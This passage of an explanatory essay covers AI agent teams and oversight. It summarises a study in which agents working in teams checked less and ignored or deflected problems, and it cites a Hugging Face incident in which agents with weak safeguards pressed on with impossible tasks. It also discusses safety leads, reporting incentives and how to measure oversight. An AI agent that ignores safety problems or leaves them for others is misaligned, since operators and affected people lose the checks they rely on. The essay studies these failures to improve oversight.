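*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks. The teams could behave less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected the problems they ran into.

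Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of organising the teams. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help, but naming a safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. These two arrangements give somebody a definite duty or provide a definite text to check against.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident fit this description fairly well, because some objected but none had the job of raising the alarm. They also had poor safeguards and a strong drive to finish impossible tasks, so a safety lead alone might not have changed much.

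On Hatta's suggestion, the experiments support giving an AI system a narrow, assigned role, such as checking each planned transfer against a written policy. They give less support to a council of AI systems meant to reach good decisions through debate. They did not test authority over the rules themselves, because the teams were doing ordinary work under rules that people had set. A safety lead is only an instruction-level limit, so an organisation would want a constraint outside the team to catch what the lead misses, and a person who can overrule the lead.

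### Why it is hard to measure what oversight achieves

The effect of an oversight body is harder to isolate than that of a monitor. Experiments can compare the same agent with and without a monitor, but there is no way to observe how 2026 would have gone without the Australian review. OpenAI also faced pressure from several sources at almost the same time, including its own board committee, the FTC, Australia's government and parliament, and customers who could leave. If OpenAI reports its next incident within a day, any of these might be the reason, or the company might simply have learned from its embarrassment.

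Comparisons between countries occasionally help. The Italian ban began suddenly and applied in only one country, so researchers could use programmers elsewhere to estimate what Italians would have produced without it. This worked because anyone can count programmers' output on a public website. Misuse of data is mostly hidden, so the same comparison would need equally thorough monitoring in each country.

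New rules also change the numbers people would use to judge them. Suppose AI agents at Australian firms cause 100 incidents in 2026 and the firms report 10. In 2027, reporting becomes mandatory, and the agents cause 60 incidents, of which the firms report 45. Reported incidents have more than quadrupled, although actual incidents have fallen by 40%. If the law also starts to count near misses, or new models have access to more tools, the two years are no longer comparable.

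Oversight bodies could use simple, inexpensive tests to produce better evidence about their own performance. A government could send a realistic test notification to one of its own public mailboxes and record how long it takes to reach someone with authority to act. Regulators could test companies by planting a harmless violation in a test system and timing the report. These tests would not show how many leaks oversight prevents, but they would give officials a measurement they could repeat every year. The evidence they would replace is a single nine-day delay, known only because a senator asked for the messages.
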